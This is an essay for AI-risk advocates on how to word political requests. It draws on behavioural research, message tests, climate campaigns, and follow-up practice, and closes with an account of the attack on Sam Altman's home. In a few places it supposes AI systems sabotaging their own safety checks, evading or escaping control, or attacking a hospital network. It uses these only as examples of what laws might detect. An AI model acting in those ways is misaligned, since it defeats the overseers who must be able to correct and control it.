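People seem able to support a policy without believing in a catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes tests in which people turn a dial while listening to show how they feel about each sentence. In the first round, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, including one that would give citizens a say over data centres.

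The attempt to make them worry went less well. The script said they should be concerned because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given warnings, and liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Engagious rewrote the script after the full extent of the Hugging Face attack emerged. An advocate with a mixed audience may do better with an event like that, because people can accept that it happened without trusting the head of an AI company.

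An advocate can look for rules that people would support for their own reasons and that would also help against loss of control. The requests in this table are suggestions, and the last column is a judgement that others would make differently.

| What the listener worries about | A request that addresses it | What it would do about loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | A right for staff to negotiate before an employer automates their work | Very little |
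| Children | Independent safety tests before a company releases a chatbot | Something, if the tests also cover the most capable models and their use inside the company |
| The environment | A local vote on a proposed data centre | Little, unless nearly every place adopts limits |
| Unaccountable power | Outside inspectors in AI companies, and protection for staff who report dangers | Quite a lot, since the same inspectors could find a system that evades control |
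| Extinction | A ban on superintelligence, or a treaty | The most, if governments enforce it |

The table suggests that unaccountable power is a better choice than environmental harm, which came first in the message tests in Britain. The request that goes with environmental harm does little for AI risk. Concern about unaccountable power leads more naturally to rules that constrain the most advanced systems. It also gives people a clear target for their anger, although an advocate would need to test whether it moves them as much as water and noise do.

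A law prompted by one harm can end up covering others. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of self-harm material online, and her father campaigned for years to hold platforms accountable for what they show children. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers much more than the material she saw. It includes duties on illegal content and age checks, and the regulator can add to its codes. Supporters of everyday framing can reasonably hope that a chatbot law would broaden in the same way.

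But the Act grew to cover more things that websites do to their users. Tests of how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager would not reveal whether a model inside a company is sabotaging its own safety checks. Someone has to write a test for that sabotage into the bill, and defend it when a minister offers to pass the rest without it. Advocates who recruit supporters through child safety should decide beforehand whether they would accept that offer.

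### Where honesty limits the choice

Every speaker leaves things out, and an advocate who leads with jobs because her audience cares about jobs has not lied. She misleads people if she lets them believe a request will do something it won't, or if she hides a reason that would change their answer. A parent who supports independent testing for her child's sake loses nothing if the advocate's main fear is extinction, because the tests protect the child either way. But a resident who spends every weekend fighting a data centre over noise might feel used if he learned that the organiser didn't care about noise and hoped to slow down AI.

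The advocate can ask herself whether listeners would still agree if they read her strategy document, because some of them will read it. Trippenbach and colleagues state openly that mobilising people around everyday concerns could create demand for policies that reduce AI risk in general. If an opponent read that passage aloud at a public meeting, an organiser who had already told residents why she was there would have much less to fear.

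She might disclose her main concern in a single sentence, such as "What worries me most is losing control of these systems, but this bill would also protect your children, and that is reason enough to support it." The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some reason to think that mentioning loss of control wouldn't weaken the appeal to protect children, though they didn't test this. A campaign could test it by adding the disclosure to half of its emails and comparing how many people in each group write to their representative.

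The connection between two dangers also has to be true. A reader's comment published by Transformer objects to treating loss of control as an extension of job losses, because loss of control involves an AI acting against its overseers. Job losses don't require that, since an employer can replace a thousand clerks with software that follows its instructions exactly. One true connection is that companies competing to automate more work have a reason to build more capable systems and give them more freedom, and both could make control harder. An advocate who can't explain such a connection in two sentences should present the dangers as separate problems.

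Soares is right at least that speakers who think extinction is the main reason to act should say so if someone asks what they fear most. People who think extinction is unlikely have no such duty, and a union officer who cares only about jobs can honestly campaign on jobs.

Ron Theusch, the truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about losing his job. An advocate could ask him to support a law that makes AI companies report serious failures to the government, and truthfully tell him that it might reveal a system escaping control before the damage spread. She should also tell him that the law would not save his job. If he will give up an evening only for an effort to protect his job, he would do better to spend it on his union or a state bill on driverless trucks, and she can ask whether he would like to hear about the reporting law another time.

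## Wording a request so that people carry it out

If Theusch agrees to support the reporting law, he still has to find out who represents him, write something and send it. He may sincerely intend to do this but be driving for the next four days. An advocate can word the request to make him more likely to follow through, but the techniques for this come from health, voting and climate campaigns, and nobody seems to have tested them on requests about AI risk.

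### How far behaviour follows intention

People who intend to vote usually do, but many would have voted anyway, so we can't learn much from them about what happens when a speaker creates a new intention. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that test this more directly. In each, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their later behaviour with that of other participants. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more than only about 64% of it. Both figures would be 50% if the treatment had no effect.

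*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes two later reviews in which the gap between changes in intention and changes in behaviour varies. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. All three reviews included only experiments that had clearly changed intentions. This favours experiments in which chance made that change look large, so the true gap may be a little narrower. But intentions predict behaviour less well when the task is difficult, and writing to a politician for the first time may be harder than going for a walk.

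Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that barely changed people's intentions but still changed their behaviour, by 0.20. Some of those treatments may have worked by making people more confident that they could act. A speaker whose audience is already convinced may therefore achieve more by making the task easier than by adding another argument.

Intentions also fade. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. Competing goals also weaken the link. So does living in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same task is harder for someone with less time and money. A nurse who doesn't write after a run of night shifts may care as much as the retired man who wrote the same evening.

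### Fear with nothing to do about it

A talk about extinction will frighten some of the audience. In the early 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain what frightened people do next.

According to Witte, a listener first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they consider whether the suggested action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are capable of it (self-efficacy). A listener who believes both tries to reduce the danger. One who sees a serious threat and no way to affect it tries to reduce the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

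Talking for an hour about the end of humanity and then making a vague request is close to the worst case in this model, because the speaker has made the threat seem enormous and said almost nothing about efficacy. Theusch's remark that he can't do anything to control AI plainly expresses low efficacy, but it doesn't show that he is managing his fear, since he might be right.

Research on frightening messages supports part of the model. Witte and Mike Allen pooled the available experiments in 2000 and found that messages combining a strong threat with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while those combining a strong threat with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. In a larger analysis in 2015, covering 127 papers and more than 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on average, about 0.29 standard deviations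 across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and better for one-off actions than for repeated ones.

But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear backfired. Even messages that didn't mention efficacy had a positive average effect, which is hard to reconcile with Witte's prediction that such messages lead people to protect themselves from the fear. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2013 by counting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In those experiments, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Their analysis tests the theory more directly, but it relies on a handful of experiments. An advocate can reasonably conclude that telling people what to do helps, but has less reason to think that leaving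 it out does harm.

Most of these experiments concerned dangers that people could reduce for themselves, by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. A listener can't remove AI risk that way. Better wording can't fully answer a listener's doubt that one email will help, because the effect of one email is small and uncertain.

### Deciding when and where

Psychologists have a well-tested remedy for people who intend to act and then don't, called an implementation intention. This is a plan that fixes when, where and how a person will act, usually in the form "If X happens, I will do Y". Theusch might decide, "When I stop for lunch on Thursday, I'll call my senator's office." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan ties the action to a cue, so the person doesn't have to decide again when the moment comes. Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2017) add that scheduling a task helps people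 remember it at the right time.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Such good results from a one-minute technique encouraged researchers to try it on a much larger scale, where the effects have usually been smaller.

*Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports the best-known field test. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic presidential primary, a professional firm phoned registered Democrats who rarely voted in primaries. One group heard a reminder that voting is a duty. A second group heard the reminder and was also asked whether they intended to vote. A third group was asked all of this plus three planning questions: what time they expected to vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just before. The reminder had no detectable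 effect. Among people the callers reached, the planning questions raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points.

The callers reached only 23% of the people on the planning list, so turnout across the whole list rose by 0.9 points, or about 175 extra votes from 19,411 people. A speaker has an advantage over callers because everyone in the room hears the question.

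The gain came entirely from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points if the callers reached them. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that the planning questions did not help people who lived with other voters because couples and families had already talked about when to vote. People in one-voter households were also more likely to answer "don't know" to the questions. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, planning questions are promising for requests about AI risk, since very few households discuss when to email a legislator.

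Later tests were less encouraging. *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* (2018) calls the Pennsylvania result largely unreplicated. In its experiment during Canada's 2015 election, planning questions raised turnout only among people who also received information about how to vote. *2018 Ballotready "make a plan to vote" impact analysis* reports no significant difference in turnout from a planning tool on an American voter-information website, possibly because the site's users were very likely to vote anyway.

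The most disappointing result comes from online courses. Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested several short exercises, including one that asked students when and how they would fit in their coursework. According to Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, nearly 250,000 students took part, and the researchers had expected a clear success after impressive results in a few courses. Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that spreading such exercises across many courses can cut their average effect to about a tenth.

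Planning seems to help more with a single act than with repeated effort. Finishing a course takes weeks, and people may drop a plan they made on the first day by the third week. At one American gym, members who chose the days and hours of their visits for the next two weeks came no more often than members who had only listed their past visits. A speaker should therefore ask listeners to plan to send one email, but shouldn't expect asking for a plan to produce a year of volunteering. The Canadian result suggests handing out the address and instructions at the same time.

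### Seventeen messages about climate change

As with AI risk, many people are concerned about climate change but few do anything political about it. For *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) asked experts to propose short online exercises that would get people to act, then tested 17 of these exercises on 31,324 Americans. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Everyone then had the chance to take various actions, which Goldwert and colleagues combined into an index for each kind of action.

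| Kind of action | Examples | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Joining a newsletter, sharing a video, promising to attend a march | Campaigns succeed when people act together, and taking part feels good | 10 points |
| Political | Signing a petition, writing to a representative | The same message | 6 points |
| Financial | Donating, promising to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels | America's natural treasures are pure and sacred | 6 points |
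| Personal | Promising to eat less beef or fly less | Climate change costs households more than they think | 6 points |

The message about acting together ranked first or second for every kind of action. It consisted of an example of a group that had advanced climate policy, followed by a prompt for people to write about their own experience. In follow-up experiments, the parts about efficacy and feeling good worked better together than either did alone. Neither appeals to guilt about America's past emissions nor a list of side benefits such as cleaner air had any effect.

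One exercise followed the same pattern as a typical talk on AI risk. It described rising seas, droughts and how the people who had contributed least would suffer most, and it presented action as the remedy. It worked less well than the hopeful message. Fear may not be the reason, because the two exercises also differed in their examples and writing tasks. But a speaker who has already spent an hour on the danger has little reason to return to it in the last minute.

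People promised action far more often than they took it. In the control group, 65% said they would attend a climate march and 68% said they would support climate-friendly politicians, while 41% wrote a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. The most effective message for letters called protecting the environment patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would increase the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. That message was not among the best on the political index, so advocates who want letters should choose messages by their effect on letter writing.

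Goldwert and colleagues presented the actions in random order and found that people did less and less as the list went on. They did not compare one request with many, but the pattern suggests that a speaker who reads out ten options should expect little action on the tenth.

Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues detected no difference between any group and the control group, but only a quarter of participants had answered the second survey, too few to rule out a lasting effect. The safest reading is that a good message can get more people to act within minutes of hearing it, and that it is unknown whether any effect remains after two weeks.

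### Telling people or inviting them

In the Extinction Rebellion trial, urgent Facebook advertisements did better than the polite ones that people said they preferred. *Tell, don’t ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) reports that in the week before a local talk, users within 30 kilometres of the city saw one advertisement inviting them to register their interest. Its picture showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people. The most effective combination was the phrase "don't stand by idly" with a picture of a flood.

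Shreedhar thinks the tone has to match the situation, because people who see a polite suggestion beside a picture of an emergency may doubt that it is an emergency. The trial measured what people clicked, so it can't confirm that explanation. If she is right, AI campaigners should also worry about asking for something far smaller than the danger they describe. People who hear "AI could kill everyone, so please share this post" may conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the warning. A small request can still make sense if the speaker explains what it is a first step towards.

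*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) found the strongest response in Birmingham and the weakest in Cardiff, although Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding. Shreedhar suspects that people there may not know about the risk or may not connect it with climate change. According to LSE, users over 45 were more likely to click. Nobody recorded whether the people who clicked went to the talks, so the trial shows which words got attention but not whether they affected turnout.

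### What may not carry over to AI

Britons have seen floods on the news for years, but few people can picture a loss of control over AI. A photograph of a server room won't convey the danger as well as a photograph of a flooded street does. If people in Cardiff didn't connect floods with climate change, an AI campaigner can't assume that listeners will connect a failed safety test with a catastrophe.

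Disagreement about remedies is a bigger obstacle. Climate campaigners argue about methods, but nearly all of them want lower emissions, so "people like you have won before" has a fairly clear meaning. Encouragement about collective action won't persuade a listener who opposes a ban on superintelligence to sign a petition for one. AI campaigners also have fewer victories to describe than climate campaigners do.

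The participants were also less motivated than people who have just spent an evening on AI risk. Goldwert and colleagues paid people from an online panel, and Extinction Rebellion advertised to strangers. Planning questions tend to work best on motivated people, so they may suit an audience that has just heard a talk. Urgent language may add less for that audience, because the talk has already made the risk feel urgent. Both points are untested guesses.

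### The last five minutes of a talk

The evidence is good enough to design a closing, provided the speaker treats that closing as a first draft. The steps below assume the speaker already knows what the listener can do and which danger to mention.

1. Make one request. "Email your MP" is one request, and "email your MP, join a group and follow us online" is three. Someone who has finished the first task can always have another.
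2. Name the person who can decide something. This step rests more on logic than on experiments. A listener can't judge whether a message would help without knowing who will read it and what that reader has the power to do.
3. Fix a time. Ask listeners when they will do it, where they will be and what they will be doing just before, and give them half a minute to write the answer down. If a vote or consultation has a deadline, say so.
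4. Give a reason it could help. One sentence is enough, and it should describe the next thing that would happen if the request succeeded. "The MP can put your question to a minister" is easier to believe than "this will make AI safe".
5. Start before anyone leaves. Listeners can find the address on their phones and write the opening line, so that they go home with a draft. The firm in the Michigan experiment went further by offering to put people through on the spot.

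Most of these steps have some support separately, but the combination is untested. In the last step, people may feel they have to join in because everyone around them is typing, and an email sent under pressure is a poor start to a longer commitment. The speaker can tell people they are free to think it over, and can ask them to begin a draft rather than send it, so that anyone who later decides against the request has lost only two minutes.

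### "Spread the word", rewritten for three listeners

A common way to end a talk on AI risk goes something like this:

> "AI could end human life within our lifetimes. The most important thing you can do now is spread the word. Thank you."

The speaker has raised the threat and then asked for something with no deadline or obvious end. A listener who mentions the talk to her sister on the way home has done what was asked, but she can't tell whether it helped.

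For the nurse in Leeds, who works shifts and has two hours a month, the speaker could say:

> "Email your MP this week and ask whether the government could order the shutdown of an AI system that its makers had lost control of. An MP can put that question to a minister, who has to reply, but I can't promise that yours will ask. Find their email address on your phone now and type the line that says where you live. Then choose when you'll finish the email. What will you be doing just before?"

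The request now has a recipient with a relevant power, and the nurse will know when she has finished. The speaker tells her what to do, as the better Extinction Rebellion advertisements did, but admits that the MP may not cooperate. The speaker also asks what she will be doing just beforehand, a question taken from the Pennsylvania phone calls. This works better for her than "tonight", when she may be on a ward. She might write, "When I've eaten after Thursday's early shift, I'll finish the email." The first line of her email matters most to the MP's staff, since it shows that she is a constituent.

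The engineer in Berlin is wondering whether to leave his job at a bank, so "spread the word" ignores the decision he actually faces. The speaker might tell him:

> "Before you resign, find out whether your skills would transfer. Here is the email address of a security engineer at an AI safety group who has agreed to answer questions. Write to her on Monday, on your way to work. Say what you do at the bank and ask what you would still have to learn. She may tell you it's a bad fit, in which case you'll have found out just by sending an email. Save her address before you go."

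Here the engineer himself decides, and the security engineer has the information he needs. The speaker has to get her consent to being contacted in advance, which is more work than telling a whole room to consider a career in AI safety. The reason for writing is also different, because the engineer can see that the message will help him make a better decision. One message to a stranger does nothing about AI risk, and the speaker doesn't claim that it does.

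The legislator's aide should get her request in private:

> "Could you draft one question for your committee's next hearing on AI? I suggest asking who can order a hospital to disconnect an AI system that is attacking its network, and how long that would take. Your boss can ask it without taking a view on a ban, and if the witness has no answer, that will be on the record. If you write it now, I can check the technical part, and you could add it to the hearing file on Monday morning."

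This version asks politely, which goes against the result of the Facebook trial. That trial involved strangers scrolling past an advertisement, whereas the aide is a professional doing the speaker a favour, and "don't stand by idly" would probably end the conversation. Her cue is opening the hearing file on Monday. The request names her employer as the person who can act, and the reason given is limited to what a hearing can do. She can finish her part in ten minutes without asking anyone's permission, which keeps her self-efficacy high without the speaker having to encourage her.

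### Sounding hopeful without overclaiming

If efficacy makes people act, advocates will be tempted to exaggerate it. Treating the two kinds of efficacy separately can help them avoid this. A speaker can be quite confident in telling listeners that they are able to send an email (self-efficacy), because it takes only a phone, an address and ten minutes, and listeners can check this on the spot. Claims that the email will have an effect (response efficacy) need more care, because they depend on what other people will do.

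| Tempting claim | Claim the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| "Every call makes a huge difference." | "When researchers got constituents to call legislators in Michigan, those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to back a bill on school bullying. Nobody has run that test on AI." |
| "Sign this and we'll win a ban." | "More than 70 British MPs and peers have asked for a ban. The government has refused so far, and we want more MPs to ask." |
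| "Your email could save the world." | "Your email could get an MP to ask a minister a question that has to be answered." |

The versions on the right are less stirring and may persuade fewer people at the event, since the successful climate message was cheerful and confident. But people who have been promised a huge difference will notice when nothing happens, and the campaigner will need those same people for the next request. That is a reason to avoid even a little exaggeration, despite the high stakes.

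Describing a group's effect is often more accurate than describing one person's, and it is closer to the message that worked in the climate study. The nurse who is looking for 21 other callers in her district can tell a colleague, "Twenty-two calls is the smallest number anyone has tested, and we have nine." This is true, and it offers the colleague a believable share in something that might work. Advocates should be equally careful about promising that taking part feels good. Shreedhar points to research suggesting that acting with others eases climate anxiety, which is a reason to invite a worried listener to a meeting, but an advocate can't guarantee that they will enjoy it.

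Some listeners will ask whether their email will work. The speaker can reply, "Probably not by itself. But if enough people here write, your MP's office may decide that somebody has to look into this, and I'd like yours to be one of the emails they count."

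## Following up, and recognising requests that fail or do harm

Suppose 20 people in the room send that email. Two weeks later, most will have had an automatic acknowledgement or nothing, and they won't know whether anybody read it. If the speaker has no way of reaching them, their involvement may well end there. A campaign needs some of them to call when a vote is near, so somebody has to write to them, ask what happened and offer something else to do.

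### Who comes back

In 1964 American civil rights groups recruited students to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, where volunteers risked beatings and worse. About a quarter of the accepted applicants withdrew. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared them with those who went. Nearly everyone in both groups believed in the cause, and the strength of their conviction differed little. Those who went had more ties to other volunteers and more experience of organising.

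Writing to an MP is much less demanding than spending a summer in Mississippi, and people with activist friends may differ from others in ways McAdam couldn't measure. The political scientist Hahrie Han tested milder actions in three field experiments, which she reported in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016). When associations tried to build a relationship with their supporters, those supporters became more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. Neither study concerned AI, but together they suggest that a speaker who wants people to return should spend the last few minutes introducing listeners from the same district to each other, even if that means cutting a slide.

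PauseAI has tried to build its chapters this way. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, plans the first event with a local organiser and helps hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with other groups, and the national chapter offers topics for its meetings and tries to make sure the group survives if its leader moves away. PauseAI admits that some early groups ended when one or two people became busy. By mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups and about 200 people applying to volunteer each month, and said that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. The number of applicants shows interest, but a group that keeps 20 of 40 applicants is in better shape than one that keeps ten of 200.

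Funding also affects whether a group will still be there to come back to. PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023. In about June 2026 it said that its funds would last until October and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive. One reader asked whether chapter organisers knew this, and what would happen to their projects if the money didn't come. Anyone who gives a group ten hours a week deserves an answer. Before sending listeners to a group, an advocate should ask how long it can pay its staff and who would run the local meeting without them. PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own employees, so losing a single grant should affect it less.

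### The second request

The best time to follow up is probably within a week or so, while people still remember why they agreed. The speaker should start by asking what happened, because the answer determines what to ask for next. The suggestions below are based on judgement.

| What the listener reports | What to ask next |
| --- | --- |
| They sent the email and got a reply | Forward the reply, and write back with one further question |
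| They sent it and heard nothing | Phone the office and ask who deals with the subject |
| They started but didn't finish | Choose ten minutes this week to finish it together by phone |
| They decided against it | Nothing, though their reason may help the speaker |
| They did it and want more | Bring one other constituent to a meeting, or take on a small job with an end date |

A second request needs its own reason, because a listener who agreed to the first may not feel bound to agree again. Campaigners often assume that a small first step makes people more willing to take a larger one. In the classic experiment, published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their front lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had previously accepted a tiny sign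 on the same subject. Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects, and many found none.

The nurse in Leeds has now emailed her MP. Asking her to speak at her union branch meeting is a larger request than asking for a second email, and it suits her better because she would be speaking to colleagues who might join her.

### Following 120 people

An organiser who wants to know whether an event worked has to keep counting after the applause. The numbers in this example are invented.

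| Stage | People | Share of the audience | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended | 120 | 100% | |
| Left contact details | 48 | 40% | 40% |
| Took a first action within two weeks | 18 | 15% | 38% |
| Took another action three months later | 6 | 5% | 33% |

The organiser could truthfully tell a donor that the event produced 48 sign-ups or six active people, but the second figure is much more informative. The earlier figures show her where she lost people. Seventy-two left without giving an address, so she might pass round the sign-up sheet before the questions, when people aren't yet rushing to leave. If sign-ups rose from 48 to 72 and the later rates stayed the same, nine people would still be active after three months. She should expect fewer, because the extra 24 people are probably less keen.

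Some of the six may have been active before they came. If two were already writing to their MPs, the talk added at most four. The organiser can find this out by asking people at the door what they have already done. If 240 people apply for 120 seats, the organiser can run a better check by allocating the seats by lot and asking all 240 three months later what they have done. The difference between the two groups is a fair estimate of what the talk added, as long as similar shares of both reply.

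She should also count actions she can verify. People can copy her into an email or forward a reply from the representative's office, and a contact form can record how many people complete it. PauseAI had no real participation figures until it introduced Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. She should count phone calls and meetings separately because they take more effort.

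Leaked records of political activity can hurt people. A visa holder or an employee of an AI company may prefer to report nothing, and the organiser should let them. For everyone else, she needs a name, an action and a date, and she can delete the records once she has counted the actions.

### Comparing two requests

Suppose the organiser can't decide whether to ask people to email their representative or to phone. She shuffles 120 cards, half with each request, and hands them out at the door. Of the 60 people she asks to phone, 12 do so (20%). Of the 60 she asks to email, 18 do so (30%). Emailing appears to win by 10 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one such event to another, gives:

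√(0.2 × 0.8 / 60 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 60) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 15 points on either side. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to 25 points. The share of people who act might be 25 points higher with the email request than with the phone request, or 5 points lower, so one event isn't enough to tell which is better.

Pooling several events narrows the interval. If three events of the same size gave the same percentages, the organiser would have 180 people for each request and an interval from about 1 to 19 points. But results may vary between events, and she needs nearly 300 people for each request, or five events, to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

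A speaker comparing two requests has to hand out cards for both at every event. If she asked for phone calls at a library and emails at a conference of experienced volunteers, any difference in the pooled totals would mostly reflect the difference between the two audiences. She should calculate the difference between the requests within each event, then average those differences, giving larger events more weight. She should also fix the number of events beforehand, because if she checks after every talk and stops as soon as one request is ahead, she will sometimes mistake chance for a real difference.

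Action after three months is rarer, so it takes longer to study. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate would require about 430 people for each request, which means eight events with every seat filled. Few local groups run that many in a year, but several groups could use the same two cards and combine their results.

Even a request that clearly gets more people to act may be the wrong choice. In this example 18 people emailed and 12 phoned, so phoning does more good overall if each call has more than 1.5 times the effect of an email. These counts don't measure that effect.

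### When a small action takes the place of a larger one

Critics of online campaigning say that people who click "like" feel they have done their part. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested a version of this in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). In one experiment at a Canadian university, some people were given a Remembrance Day poppy and wore it where others could see it, some received one in an envelope, and others got none. When later asked to donate to veterans, people who had received the poppy in an envelope gave the most, while those who wore it openly gave about as much as those who got none. Kristofferson and colleagues suggest that public support already satisfies a wish to look good, whereas private support makes people think about what they value.

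The public poppy failed to raise donations above the level of the group that got no poppy, but it did not reduce them below it, so this study does not show that token actions crowd out real ones, although people often cite it as proof. A year later, in *Substitute or Stepping Stone?*, Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein did report substitution, because people who had taken an easy online action became less willing to join offline ones. In an experiment by Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh, however, people who signed an online petition were more likely than those who declined to donate to a related charity. Participants chose whether to sign, so the signers may have cared more from the start. The evidence is too mixed to justify either giving up petitions or relying on them.

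An organiser can check her own counts for signs that signing a petition is replacing further action. If many people sign but almost none of them turn up at the next stage, while people who got a harder request keep coming, signing may be satisfying the signers' wish to help. She can then ask for the harder action first and offer the petition only to people who can't manage it. Kristofferson and colleagues also found that public support led to more help when people had thought about the values they shared with the cause, so she might try adding a space to the petition for "why this matters to me".

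### Requests that cost too much

A listener who has agreed to something beyond their means often goes quiet or keeps apologising for being late. Others do what the advocate asked but spend their rent money or lose a job as a result. The advocate may see only the commitment and praise it, but she should ask what the listener is giving up to do the task, and offer to withdraw the request before the listener has to ask. Saying "I shouldn't have asked you for that. Would an hour in March be easier?" leaves the listener free to return.

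Exhaustion comes later, usually to the people who do the most. *Nobody's Paying Me to Cry*, by Paul Gorski and colleagues, draws on interviews with American animal-rights activists who had burned out. The activists blamed the emotional weight of the cause, but also other activists, describing infighting and a culture in which resting looked like disloyalty. Interviews with people who burned out can't show how common these conditions are among people who didn't, but they do suggest that a group can cause some of the burnout itself, and so could prevent that part.

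Rest is harder to justify for someone who expects an AI catastrophe within three years. A warning sign is one volunteer who answers every message and has nobody to stand in for them. The group can give each role a deputy and an end date, after which the volunteer continues only if they agree to again. The head of PauseAI worked full-time without pay for two years. A volunteer without savings can't do the same, and a group that treats such sacrifice as normal will lose people who would have given four hours a month for a decade.

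### Despair

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% can still sleep, work and enjoy their children, while someone who puts it at 10% may be unable to do any of these. So what people say about their own lives is a better sign of despair than their estimate. A listener who has stopped sleeping, dropped out of a course or said that there is no point in seeing a doctor needs help whatever the true probability is.

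A friend or a doctor is a better first suggestion for this person than a task. Acting with others does seem to ease some people's anxiety, but a letter to a senator doesn't treat depression, and if the senator ignores it, the listener may take the silence as confirmation. An advocate can also suggest a break from AI news. Arguing about the estimate rarely helps someone in this state, and neither does cheerful reassurance that the advocate doesn't believe.

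### When one party owns the cause

More Democratic than Republican supporters already call AI very important to their vote. If volunteers come mostly from one side, meetings may fill with jokes about the other, and a Republican who attends once will not come back. Organisers can tell this is happening when all the politicians who accept their invitations belong to one party, or when volunteers start blaming AI risk on a particular president.

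One party's support does help. A party that adopts the cause can give it hearings and floor time, and in Britain a governing party with a majority can pass a law alone. But in the US Senate, a measure that only one party supports usually falls short of the 60 votes it needs. The next president can revoke an executive order, and a treaty would have to last beyond one presidency.

The remedy starts with choosing who makes the request and what to ask for. A Republican legislator is more likely to listen to a constituent who votes in his primary than to a visiting speaker. PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 included panellists from four political families. An organiser in Ohio could do something similar with two speakers who disagree about taxes. If one party still refuses every invitation, the campaign can proceed without it, but should keep asking and record its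 requests.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary device. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Police said he was carrying a document calling for AI companies' chief executives and investors to be killed (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*). He warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

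Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and that a mental health crisis explained what happened. Courthouse News reported that at an earlier hearing she said he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, and a prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report.

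ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on 8 July. Ward said her client had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said she was not seeking that for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial, so the prosecution's account was still an allegation.

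#### His contact with campaign groups

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages there, none with an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI condemned the attack "and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group routinely does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them.

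*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one of his posts from December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Many people who would never hurt anyone write sentences like that. He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting.

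### Whether alarming messages radicalise people

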